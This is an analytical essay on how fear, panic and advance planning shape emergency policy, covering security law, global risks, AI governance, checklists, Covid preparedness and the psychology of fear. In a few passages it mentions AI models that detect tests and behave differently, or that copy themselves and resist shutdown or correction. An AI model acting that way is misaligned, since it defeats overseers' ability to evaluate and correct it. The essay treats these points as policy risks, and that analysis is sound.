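Vermeule (2005) argues in *Libertarian Panics* that the mechanisms critics blame for security panics, such as reliance on examples that come easily to mind and people copying one another, have no built-in bias towards security. They should therefore also produce libertarian panics, in which an alarmed public becomes irrationally convinced that justified security measures are attacks on freedom. The memory of Japanese American internment, for example, could make people overestimate the danger of a much milder law. Vermeule thinks such episodes have occurred regularly in American history, and adds that a readiness to diagnose security panics can itself be a symptom of a libertarian panic.

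The rules reformers want would make it harder to pass repressive laws in a security panic, but they would also make it easier to block sensible laws in a libertarian panic. Vermeule concludes that the best arrangements must protect civil liberties less than the reformers want.

That conclusion points in the right direction if the reformers gave no thought to the second kind of error, but it doesn't establish how far to move. Suppose that attacks lead to ten new measures. Six are excessive and do 10 units of net harm each, while the other four do 10 units of net good each. If strict courts strike down three of the excessive measures and one of the good ones, they save 30 units and lose 10, so strict review is well worth having. If a panic about liberty leads them to strike down two excessive measures and three good ones, they save 20 and lose 30. Whether strict review helps depends on how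 often each kind of mistake occurs, so Vermeule's argument relies heavily on his examples.

According to the Cato Institute's *Libertarian Paranoia Strikes Deep*, a hostile commentary from a libertarian think tank, Vermeule's two main examples are the American Revolution and opposition to the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after September 2001. Vermeule defended section 215 of the Act, which let the government obtain business records in national security investigations, on the ground that grand juries had long had a similar power without judicial oversight. Critics at the time worried about library records, but it later emerged that the government had secretly used section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled that the section did not authorise this.

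The ruling helps Vermeule slightly, because it means the text of section 215 was about as limited as he had said. But the critics' deeper worry was that officials would stretch their powers in secret. Officials did so, and a fear Vermeule had called hysterical turned out to have understated what happened. Even Cass Sunstein, who found Vermeule's paper persuasive and wrote a column on how to spot a "paranoid libertarian", served on a presidential review group that questioned how the National Security Agency was using its powers.

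Vermeule chose a poor example, but his point about symmetry is still good. Nothing in the psychology of fear guarantees that people will fear terrorists more than they fear their own police, so a critic who counts only security panics misses the errors caused by excessive fear of the government.

### What an emergency makes possible

The law professor Tushnet (2004), in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, agrees with Posner and Vermeule that the evidence for the ratchet and for panic is weak. He proposes a different explanation for bad emergency laws. Some officials want more control over the population even before an attack, but opposition holds them back. An attack weakens that opposition. The officials then use public fear to win support for what they already wanted, and are likely to exaggerate the threat to get it.

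On Tushnet's account, officials need not be afraid themselves. Public fear changes what they can get away with but does not affect their judgement. If this is right, teaching ministers to keep calm would do very little to improve their decisions.

In their reply, Posner and Vermeule accept that emergencies widen the range of what is politically possible, but ask why the results should be bad. They cite reforms that came out of emergencies. The Civil War led to the emancipation of the slaves and the constitutional amendments that followed, and the Great Depression led to social security and labour regulation. Women won the vote in the wake of the First World War, and in the Second the need to staff essential industries opened jobs that had been closed to them. Wars often extend the franchise, they argue, because a government has no good answer to soldiers who ask why they may fight but not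 vote. Rulers who need taxes and recruits must make concessions to the people who supply them, which brings the interests of rulers and ruled closer together than in peacetime. Politicians use tricks in emergencies, but they also use them in normal times, and for good ends as well as bad.

Posner and Vermeule's list is a useful correction to a literature that is mostly about wartime abuses, but they chose reforms that nearly everyone now approves of. James Lewis's list of failed doomsday warnings is selective in the same way. During the Second World War, factories hired more women, but the American government also held Japanese Americans in camps. Some of the reforms did not need a war. Women could vote in New Zealand from 1893 and in Australia from 1902, and Congress enacted the American income tax in 1913, although Posner and Vermeule credit the First World War with creating it. Their most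 recent example was President Bush's foreign policy after September 2001, which they compared with Woodrow Wilson's idealism without saying whether it was good or bad. When they wrote, American forces had occupied Iraq for a year without finding the weapons stockpiles that were the main official reason for invading.

Posner and Vermeule claim that emergency policies are no more likely to be bad than other policies, and suggest that they are often better. Neither side's list of cases can establish this, but both support Tushnet's more neutral idea that an emergency removes obstacles, and that the result then depends a good deal on which proposals already had support. Abolitionists were already pushing for emancipation, for example, and section 215 had the backing of officials who wanted more records.

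The two sides also disagree about the courts. Posner and Vermeule say that judges should not block the change, because the public is united and the change will often do good. Cole (2008), in *No Reason to Believe*, replies that because a country relies on its executive for security, it should doubt the executive's ability to give liberty enough weight. This is the strongest answer to Posner and Vermeule, and it would hold even if fear always sharpened people's judgement. A calm security agency still has good reason to collect too many phone records if it is judged on whether attacks happen.

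### Dangers that nobody's government owns

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, asked why states do so little about dangers that threaten everyone, such as nuclear war. He called this "macrosecuritization failure" in his doctoral dissertation, which is outlined in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the threat is to humanity as a whole.

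No world government exists to declare such an emergency, so in practice the great powers decide. Sears describes two competing stories that leaders can accept. In one, a technology endangers humankind and states must control it together. In the other, it endangers the nation because a rival may get it first. Which story prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups promoting each story, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. When these conditions favour the national story, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

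His first case is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic work, and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments understood what the weapons could do, but each feared the other more than it feared the weapons, and the plan failed. His other cases are the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

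Sears is an unusual ally for defenders of alarm because he thinks states fear the shared danger too little and one another too much, so a general increase in fear could make matters worse. He had already warned in *Existential Security* (2020) that treating such threats as national security matters could aggravate them. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this warning to AI. It criticises *Situational Awareness*, an influential essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for helping to create the dangerous rivalry it claims only to describe.

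*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds that none of the many attempts to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. But states may still control a threat they fail to securitize. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons, although it had no system of inspection and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The world has also avoided nuclear war since 1945 without the international authority proposed in 1946, though that may be luck. A run of good outcomes is weak evidence that a threat is under control when a single bad one could end the series. Sears argues that underreaction is the greater danger mostly because extinction is irreversible, while a government can repeal a needless treaty.

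The argument is sound but incomplete, because it may understate the harm of needless controls. An authority strong enough to stop every state from building a technology would also be hard to dismantle. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise this worry in the subtitle of *Existential security*, a response to Sears, where they ask whether the idea means safeguarding humanity or "globalising power".

Alarm about AI doesn't have to lead to extraordinary powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examines 25 texts from government agencies, technical bodies and the media. It finds both language that names enemies and justifies extraordinary measures and language that describes risks and calls for prevention through ordinary regulation. There is also a tension in the texts between treating AI as a contest between nations and treating it as a danger to humanity, as Sears would have expected.

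### Waiting for evidence about AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with the help of more than a hundred experts, calls the central problem of timing an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come before they are ready. Testing only partly solves this, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two settings.

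Whether a government should wait for proof of a danger depends partly on how large the harm would be and how likely it is to arrive before the proof. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger will do 100 units of harm unless a rule costing 10 units is in force. Acting now costs 10. If the proof is certain to arrive before the harm, waiting has an expected cost of 2, because the government pays for the rule only if the danger is real. But if a real danger has a 44% chance of doing its harm before the proof arrives, waiting has the same expected cost as acting. For a harm of 1,000 units, this break-even chance falls to about 4%.

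People can therefore agree on the evidence about today's AI systems and still disagree about regulation, because they differ over whether proof of danger will come in time to act on it.

Asking for more evidence can also be a way to delay regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s responded to proposed regulation by demanding better proof. Kayser-Bril used the tobacco story to accuse AI companies of distracting the public with distant catastrophes, whereas this paper uses it to warn against a standard of proof so high that governments neglect whole classes of risk. Such a standard is hard to meet because new dangers have no track record, and because the companies that build AI hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release.

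This doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling, and Casper and his co-authors don't claim that it does. They value evidence highly and propose that the first rules should be ones that produce it. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of advanced models, reports of incidents, access for outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers. In the calculation above, suppose the harm would be 100 units and there is a 40% chance that it would come before the proof. Waiting then has an expected loss of 9.2 units. If reporting rules add a burden of 1 unit but halve that chance, the total falls to 6.6, which is less than for either acting at once or simply waiting. A critic of hasty regulation could accept most of this. However, a reporting rule helps only if someone is prepared to act on the reports.

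### The case for acting before there is proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that proof of the danger will come too late to act on. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) begins with how modern AI systems are made. Engineers don't write a system's behaviour line by line but train it, adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system much more capable than people would probably have aims its makers did not choose, and that it would use the world's resources for those aims and leave none for humans. They think people could not correct the mistake afterwards, because such a capable system would resist. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.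 They want an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence now.

They don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive. They consider the matter urgent because they can't rule out an early date and don't expect a clear signal beforehand. Yudkowsky made the second point in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, using an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky interprets this to mean that a fire alarm gives people little information beyond what they get from the smoke, but makes it socially acceptable to leave.

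The experiment complicates the theory of availability cascades, in which people take one another's alarm as evidence of danger, because the students seem to have treated one another's calm as evidence of safety. The same process that leads a society to believe in a false danger can also lead it to dismiss a real one, even if no one is reasoning badly.

The case for a halt depends heavily on the claim that there will be no useful second chance. If weaker systems fail first, in ways that teach engineers how to control stronger ones, harm is much less likely to come before proof of the danger, and waiting looks more sensible. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a visible failure well short of catastrophe, the sort of warning that Yudkowsky thought might never come in a form people would act on. He and Soares could answer that lessons from a system that can't resist correction may not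 carry over to one that can. Nobody yet has the evidence to settle whether they do, and that question matters more to the argument than any prediction about dates.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for something similar on weaker premises. Its signatories, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Someone could sign it without believing that disaster is likely, as long as they think developers should have to show the technology is safe before they build it, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous.

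Both proposals call for stopping quickly and then taking time over later decisions. Like the Berlin airlift, which gave officials a month to think, they are interim measures. But a ban that lasts until scientists agree could last for decades if they never do. Higgs's warning about temporary measures would then apply to a policy that its supporters adopted to avoid haste.

### What should happen if alarm helps

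If this view is right, governments mostly underreact to unfamiliar dangers until something frightens them, as many did with Covid-19 in early 2020. Fear then moves their estimates of the risk closer to the best evidence available at the time. If fear usually makes them greatly overestimate the risk compared with that evidence, the critics are right. The view also implies that people under threat search more widely for options, at least when the situation is new to them. If Vermeule is right, researchers who look for both will find overreactions against security measures about as often as overreactions in favour of them. Sears's argument would fail if rival powers regularly put shared dangers ahead of their fear of one another.

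The strongest evidence against this view would be many cases in which officials acted early and well on undramatic expert advice while the public paid no attention. Alarm would then be only one way to get a government to act, and perhaps one with serious drawbacks. If the view is right, years of reports and hearings on AI should have produced few binding rules, and most existing rules should have followed an incident or a public scare.

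## The view that preparation matters more than fear

Critics and defenders of alarm focus on how fear affects decision-makers, but a third group thinks advance planning matters more. On this view, a frightened official with a good plan will usually do better than a calm one who has to improvise. This group recommends precommitment, which means deciding in calm conditions what to do if a specified event occurs.

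The law professor Stephen Holmes opens *In Case of Emergency* (2009) by describing how two hospital nurses rushed in to give his daughter a transfusion as she lay in a coma after a fall. One nurse read out the blood type on the bag, and the other read out the daughter's name and blood type from her chart. Then they swapped the bag and the chart and repeated the check. This script takes time that a patient in danger may not have, but emergency staff follow it because they know that hurried people make basic mistakes and that the wrong blood can kill.

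Holmes thinks people under pressure go wrong in predictable ways. They freeze, panic, or fixate on one danger and miss another, and they are reluctant to admit mistakes while they can still correct them. People have these weaknesses even in an emergency unlike any before it, so rules that guard against them are still useful.

He also thinks rules make fast action better as well as safer, because nobody has to stop and work out who does what, and because a team can't rehearse discretion the way it can rehearse a rule. Nurses who check the blood by rote have more attention left for whatever is unusual about the patient, so a fixed script and improvisation can work together.

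Holmes was arguing against lawyers in the Bush administration, and scholars sympathetic to them, who wanted to free the president from legal constraints in fighting terrorism. They believed those constraints protected liberty but reduced security. Holmes replied that some rules, including the duty to let others check a decision, also improve security, so a government that abandons them may leave its country less free and no safer.

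### Urgent emergencies and new ones

Much of Holmes's argument depends on separating two meanings of "emergency". One is an urgent event such as a house fire, which leaves no time to think but may be familiar to the fire brigade. The other is a new kind of threat, which may last for years. Holmes puts the threat of nuclear terrorism in the second group. It had no real precedent, but it would last for decades, so officials had time to consult people and revise their plans. Advocates of unchecked presidential power, he says, confuse the two and treat a new threat as if it also left no time to think.

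Holmes recommends first-order rules for urgent events. These tell people what to do, such as "always wash your hands before inserting a stent". For new and lasting threats, he recommends second-order rules, which tell people how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. For example, a legislature can set out how officials must make and review each decision to hold someone without charge, even though it can't list in advance everyone the government may hold.

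First-order rules suit what Hermann calls reflexive situations, which officials saw coming, and second-order rules suit innovative ones, which leave time to think. Holmes's argument is less useful in a full crisis, which takes officials by surprise and leaves them little time to think.

### Posner's reply

Eric Posner (2013) attacks this point in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* by comparing a speed limit of 60 miles an hour with an instruction to drive carefully. The limit is easy to apply but ignores relevant facts. A skilled driver doing 65 on an empty road breaks it, while a novice doing 60 at night in heavy traffic does not. Legislators accept such errors when a situation recurs, because they can spend a long time designing the rule and then use it thousands of times. Posner argues that in an unusual situation it is better to tell people the goal and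 let them use their judgement.

Hospital staff sometimes need to use judgement even when a rule is strict. Posner points out that they should break the rule about washing hands if the tap water is contaminated, although Holmes says the rule has no exceptions.

On 11 September 2001 the American government didn't know how many more attackers were in the country or what they planned. Posner says the existing protocols were "worthless". Officials had to write new ones quickly, and they did so mostly in secret because terrorists would study them. Doctors can publish their protocols because patients have no reason to evade them.

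Posner adds that the Bush administration liked protocols that it wrote itself. A leaked memo on waterboarding specified how far above the prisoner's face interrogators should pour the water and for how many seconds they could restrict the prisoner's breathing. He uses this example to argue that Holmes's criticism is misdirected. The memo also shows a danger in Holmes's view, because a script can help people carry out a terrible policy calmly and consistently.

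Posner is persuasive about first-order rules, but much less so about second-order ones. A duty to consult an outside adviser, or to review each detention after a month, does not depend on knowing what form an attack will take. Secrecy and haste might justify suspending such duties for days or weeks, yet Posner says the courts gave the executive almost complete deference for at least five to seven years. He also concedes that the case for deference would be weaker after another al-Qaeda attack, because officials would know more about the enemy.

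How much a plan is worth depends on how often it fits the emergency. Suppose following a plan turns out 10 units better than improvising when it fits, and 30 units worse when it doesn't. The plan is worth following only if it fits more than 75% of the time. If responders are allowed to abandon the plan, and do so in half of the cases where it doesn't fit, the threshold falls to 60%. But frightened people may also abandon a plan that fits. If they do that in a fifth of the cases where it fits, the threshold rises to about 65%.

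An emergency caused by a new technology may be unfamiliar but still call for much of a familiar response. Nobody had seen anything quite like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but for the victim it was a break-in, and computer security teams have long had procedures for cutting off access, preserving the records and warning the people affected. Posner's objection is stronger for an AI system that copies itself to other computers or resists being shut down, because nobody has much practice with that. His point about secrecy also applies if AI models can tell when someone is testing them, as the *International AI Safety Report* warned, because they are then less like patients and more like opponents who can study the protocol.

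### Checklists in the operating theatre

Researchers can test part of Holmes's argument directly, because a hospital can stage the same emergency many times. *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events*, by the nursing professor Leslie Hoffman, summarises a randomised trial of this kind that Arriaga and co-authors published in 2013. The researchers recruited 17 operating-theatre teams from three American hospitals and put them through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team handled half of its crises with written checklists and half from memory, in a randomly assigned split. They counted how often teams left out steps known to save lives.

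Teams missed 23% of the steps when working from memory and 6% when using checklists. After adjustment for the hospital, the type of crisis, learning and fatigue, teams were 0.28 times as likely to miss a step with a checklist as without one. Every team did better with the checklists. Of the participants, 97% said they would want the checklists used if they were the patient.

This is good evidence that a script helps skilled people under time pressure, though the pressure was milder than in a real emergency and no patient could die. The trial also measured the number of steps completed, not survival. Every crisis had a known correct treatment, so the trial provides little evidence about the kind of emergency Posner had in mind.

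Other simulations found similar benefits. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one on a surgical ward in which an aid cut omitted steps from 33% to 10%, and another in intensive care in which a checklist raised the number of key items completed from 7 to 9. However, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a randomised trial in which primary-care staff faced simulated emergencies at their own workplaces, and the checklists made no significant difference. Staff used the adrenaline injector incorrectly in 76% of instances, which suggests that a checklist can remind people of a step without giving them the skill to do it.

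Checklists can also do harm. Staff may fixate on the list or pick up the wrong one, according to *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid*, and some worry that using one will make them look unprofessional. Clinicians often leave such aids unused even when they are available, which is why Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025) surveyed anaesthesia staff at an American academic hospital in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?* A government's contingency plan could easily go unused too, especially if the ministers who need it have never rehearsed it.

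### Did prepared countries lose fewer people to Covid?

Covid-19 was a much larger test. In October 2019, shortly before the pandemic, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners published the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. If preparation matters, countries with high scores should have had fewer deaths.

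Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries rated as better prepared seemed to have more deaths. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared countries' preparedness scores with their reported deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the Global Health Security index and 0.37 for the World Health Organization's separate assessment, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a positive number means that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths.

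The result depended partly on when researchers measured it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 between index score and death rate in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom early in the pandemic. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* attributes much of the early pattern to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that began sooner in richer countries.

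Poor counting alone could have made better-prepared countries appear to do worse. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that by the end of 2021 rich countries had recorded about 75% of their Covid deaths and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. If a country in each group really lost 1,000 people per million, the first would report 750 and the second 90, so the country with better records would appear to have about eight times the death rate. Countries with high preparedness scores also tend to have older populations, and about 80% of Covid deaths were among people aged 60 or over.

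Once Ledesma and co-authors adjusted for missing deaths, age and national income, the relationship reversed. A 10% higher score was associated with a death rate about 16% lower after 100 days and 10% lower after 300 days, though the second figure is only just distinguishable from no effect. An earlier paper, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), also found lower death rates in better-prepared countries. It used excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal times, which include undiagnosed Covid deaths. Some of its authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they had a stake in the index.

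*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a different doubt. Across 59 countries with complete monthly records, higher scores on the index went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the study separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. Splitting a small sample makes a real effect harder to detect, but the finding also fits another explanation. A rich country with a competent civil service scores well on the index and would probably cope better with an epidemic even without a plan.

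PHCC, a public health communication centre in New Zealand, reports that higher scores predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries, but that scores had no meaningful relationship with excess mortality in island countries.

The early studies were therefore misleading, and the later ones give preparedness modest support. But the later studies are a weak test of precommitment, because the index mostly measures capacity, such as laboratories and surveillance. In the study by Jang and co-authors, the only parts of the index that clearly predicted mortality in 2021 were early detection and the "risk environment", which covers things like effective government. Neither measures whether ministers had decided in advance what would make them act, or whether they kept to that decision.

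### Plans for an AI emergency

Several proposals for AI aim to work out policy before people are frightened. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (March 2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding international agreement on AI close to impossible for now, but that a disaster could briefly make one possible. They want governments to have the agreement texts ready by then.

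Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States led work on a draft years before other governments were willing to agree, and the draft sped up the deal when they were. An AI treaty drafted this way would have a fixed core and optional modules, so negotiators could match it to the disaster. Governments would also agree on "red lines", levels or types of AI risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger a prepared response, such as compulsory reporting if someone used AI to help design a biological weapon.

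At home, governments would give their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. They would also write emergency powers that take effect automatically under stated conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny.

This would save time, but less of the thinking could happen in advance than the plan implies. To make drafting easier, Wilkinson and co-authors would leave the hardest questions, including enforcement and who bears the costs, until governments come to approve the treaty, which could be in the middle of the crisis. A text written in advance also may not be good. In Tushnet's account of emergency laws, officials use an attack to win powers they already wanted. Having a draft ready would help them too. Wilkinson and co-authors don't try to say what good AI governance would contain,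 and they call their own approach second-best.

China has gone further in fitting AI into an existing emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases that Chinese law uses for other disasters: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

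This spares officials from having to invent a chain of command during an emergency. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and Zhang and co-authors find that Chinese AI rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks and require companies to apply safeguards when a model fails one.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gave if-then commitments a general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon unless it has strong protection against theft and misuse. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the promise, and the optimists give up little if the capability never appears. Anthropic published the first corporate policy of this kind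 in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

Preparation doesn't entirely remove the need for alarm, because someone has to care enough to prepare. Fear after one crisis may make a calm response to the next one possible. Several of the institutions that Wilkinson and co-authors admire came out of earlier scares. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, after the crash of 2008.

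### Wrong triggers, ignored plans and dropped promises

A plan triggered by a specific event can fail if nobody can tell whether the event has occurred. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a capability threshold in its policy, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That was a sensible response to doubt, but the case shows that a trigger that seems exact when written may still require judgement under pressure.

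False alarms are a problem even for fairly good tests. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous capability, and a test detects it 80% of the time but gives a false alarm for 10% of safe models. Of 100 models, the test will flag 8 dangerous ones and 9 safe ones, so more than half of its alarms will be false. Safeguards that cause little disruption would still be worth applying after every alarm, but a government that shut down a company's systems each time would soon face pressure to stop.

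The opposite failure is to see the trigger and do nothing. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Covid-19 in January 2020, but governments then each chose their own response. Some AI companies have not even published their triggers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies began signing a pledge to publish thresholds and say what they would do if a model crossed them. Eight of the 20 signatories had not published a policy, according to Zhang and colleagues.

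Making the response automatic, as Chatham House suggests for emergency powers, makes a trigger harder to ignore. It also makes a false alarm more harmful, because no one checks whether the threat is real first. A reasonable compromise is to automate only steps that are easy to reverse, such as preserving records or pausing a system for a day, and to give any larger power an expiry date.

Finally, whoever makes a promise may withdraw it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, a change it attributed to the difficulty of acting when competitors did not. Laws can make such promises harder to ignore. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. But developers write their own frameworks, and the maximum fine is small for companies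 that spend billions on computing.

Changing a commitment can be reasonable. Posner is right that a rule nobody can correct is dangerous, particularly when knowledge is growing as fast as it is in AI. But the timing of the change matters. A company that rewrites a threshold long before any model is near it, and explains why, is still deciding in calm conditions. If it waits until a valuable model is about to cross the threshold, the commitment has failed, because it was meant to constrain the company in that situation.

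## What fear, stress and time pressure do to judgement

Deciding in advance is worth the trouble mainly if people judge worse when they are frightened, stressed or short of time. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on these conditions, usually one at a time, and found that their effects differ. Many of the experiments measure changes in people's willingness to take risks rather than error, and a cautious choice can be wise or foolish.

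### Fear and caution

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 measurements of fear's effect from 68 samples, totalling 9,544 people. Some researchers frightened volunteers with pictures, music or memories, while others compared anxious people with calmer ones. Participants chose between options such as a certain $10 or a 50% chance of $20, or judged how likely or how bad various misfortunes would be. On average, more fearful people took fewer risks and gave higher estimates of risk, with a correlation of 0.22.

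A correlation of 0 would mean that fear didn't predict caution at all, and a correlation of 1 would mean that it predicted caution perfectly. Squaring 0.22 gives about 0.05, so differences in fear account for about 5% of the differences in caution. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 57% of the more fearful half of a large group would also be in the more cautious half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. In the studies that deliberately frightened people, the average correlation was only about 0.15, which lowers that share to 55%.

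Results varied widely around that average, from −0.52, where fearful people took many more risks, to 0.84. Of the 136 effects, 76 were statistically significant in the expected direction, 4 were significant in the opposite direction, and 56 were not significant. Effects were larger for people with anxiety disorders and when real money was at stake, but Wake and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. The studies that produced the most fear did not find the biggest effects, which weakens the assumption that a terrified cabinet will misjudge a danger more than a worried one.

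The link between anxiety and risk-taking may be even weaker for everyday risks. In *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024) found that anxious people reported only slightly less risk-taking on a standard questionnaire, with a correlation of −0.04 across ten samples.

None of this shows that fear makes people choose badly. Someone who takes the certain $10 over a 50% chance of $20 loses nothing on average, and a higher estimate of a danger may be more accurate than a lower one. Wake and colleagues also studied only fear unrelated to the choice, such as fear from watching a frightening film before gambling. A minister's fear of an epidemic is a response to the epidemic, so it may reflect real information.

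Da Silva Castanheira, Sharp and Otto (2021), in *The impact of pandemic-related worry on cognitive functioning and risk-taking*, studied fear of a real danger. They tested 1,517 people in the United States between April and June 2020. Those who worried more about Covid-19 processed information more slowly and were worse at keeping a goal in mind. But in a gambling task, their choices followed the stated odds more closely than other people's. Sunstein's idea of probability neglect would lead us to expect the opposite. The study only partly tests that idea, because someone who weighs the odds of a gamble carefully might still ignore the odds of catching a virus.

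How people view a decision can reverse fear's effect on risk-taking. In *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, participants who felt more fear took fewer risks when they immersed themselves in a scenario, but more risks when the researchers told them to view it from a distance. An adviser who urges a frightened minister to step back may therefore lead the minister to take too many risks instead of too few.

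### Fear or anger?

In November 2001, two months after the attacks on New York and Washington, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports that they reached people at home through WebTV, an early internet service for televisions. Some participants saw news reports chosen to frighten them, such as one on bioterrorism, while others saw reports chosen to anger them, such as one showing some Arabs celebrating the attacks.

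Lerner and her colleagues reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* that fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, while anger lowered both. The same pattern appeared among people who were already fearful or angry. Fearful people tended to favour conciliation, such as better relations with the Muslim world, whereas angry people favoured measures such as deporting foreigners without valid visas, according to Vedantam's *Washington Post* report *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003).

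Both groups greatly overestimated the danger. On average, participants put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%. Even daily attacks as deadly as 11 September would have killed about 0.4% of Americans in a year. This supports the critics' claim that the public misjudges risk after an attack, but angry people made the same mistake, so fear can't be the whole reason.

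Anger probably lowers estimates of risk partly because it brings a sense of certainty and control, as *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) explains. Fear and anger would therefore distort different parts of a decision. In the earlier example of a month's deliberation, a fearful government would overestimate the chance of disaster during the month, so delay would seem too dangerous. An angry government would underestimate the chance that its favoured measure was wrong, so it would see little point in holding hearings. Because both would act immediately, a historian might wrongly blame fear for the angry government's decision.

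Later experiments suggest that anger explains much of what people blame on fear. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes three experiments by Fade Eadeh and Alan Lambert with more than 2,000 participants. After reminders of terrorism, people moved towards conservative views, and anger rather than fear accounted for the shift. Angry participants gave more support to aggressive military policies against Islamists, but did not change their minds about abortion or big business. Eadeh had earlier found that anger over threats to health care or the environment moved people towards liberal policies on those subjects.

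In *Terrified or Enraged?*, Wayne (2023) used a larger sample of 5,499 American adults, who read an invented news story about a terrorist attack that killed at least two people. Some then wrote about what made them angry about terrorism, and others about what frightened or reassured them. Fear and anger both increased support for retaliation, but only anger increased the wish to punish the attackers for its own sake. Wayne also analysed social media posts after 16 real attacks in the United States and found more anger than fear.

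So frightened people may also favour force, if they think it will prevent the next attack. Giner-Sorolla's *Anger and Fear Toward Terrorism* similarly found that anger and fear each predicted both offensive and defensive reactions. In the studies that Wake and colleagues reviewed, frightened people differed slightly less from angry people, if anything, than from people in a neutral mood. This is another reason to doubt that fear makes people cautious and anger makes them bold, because the difference from angry people should then be larger.

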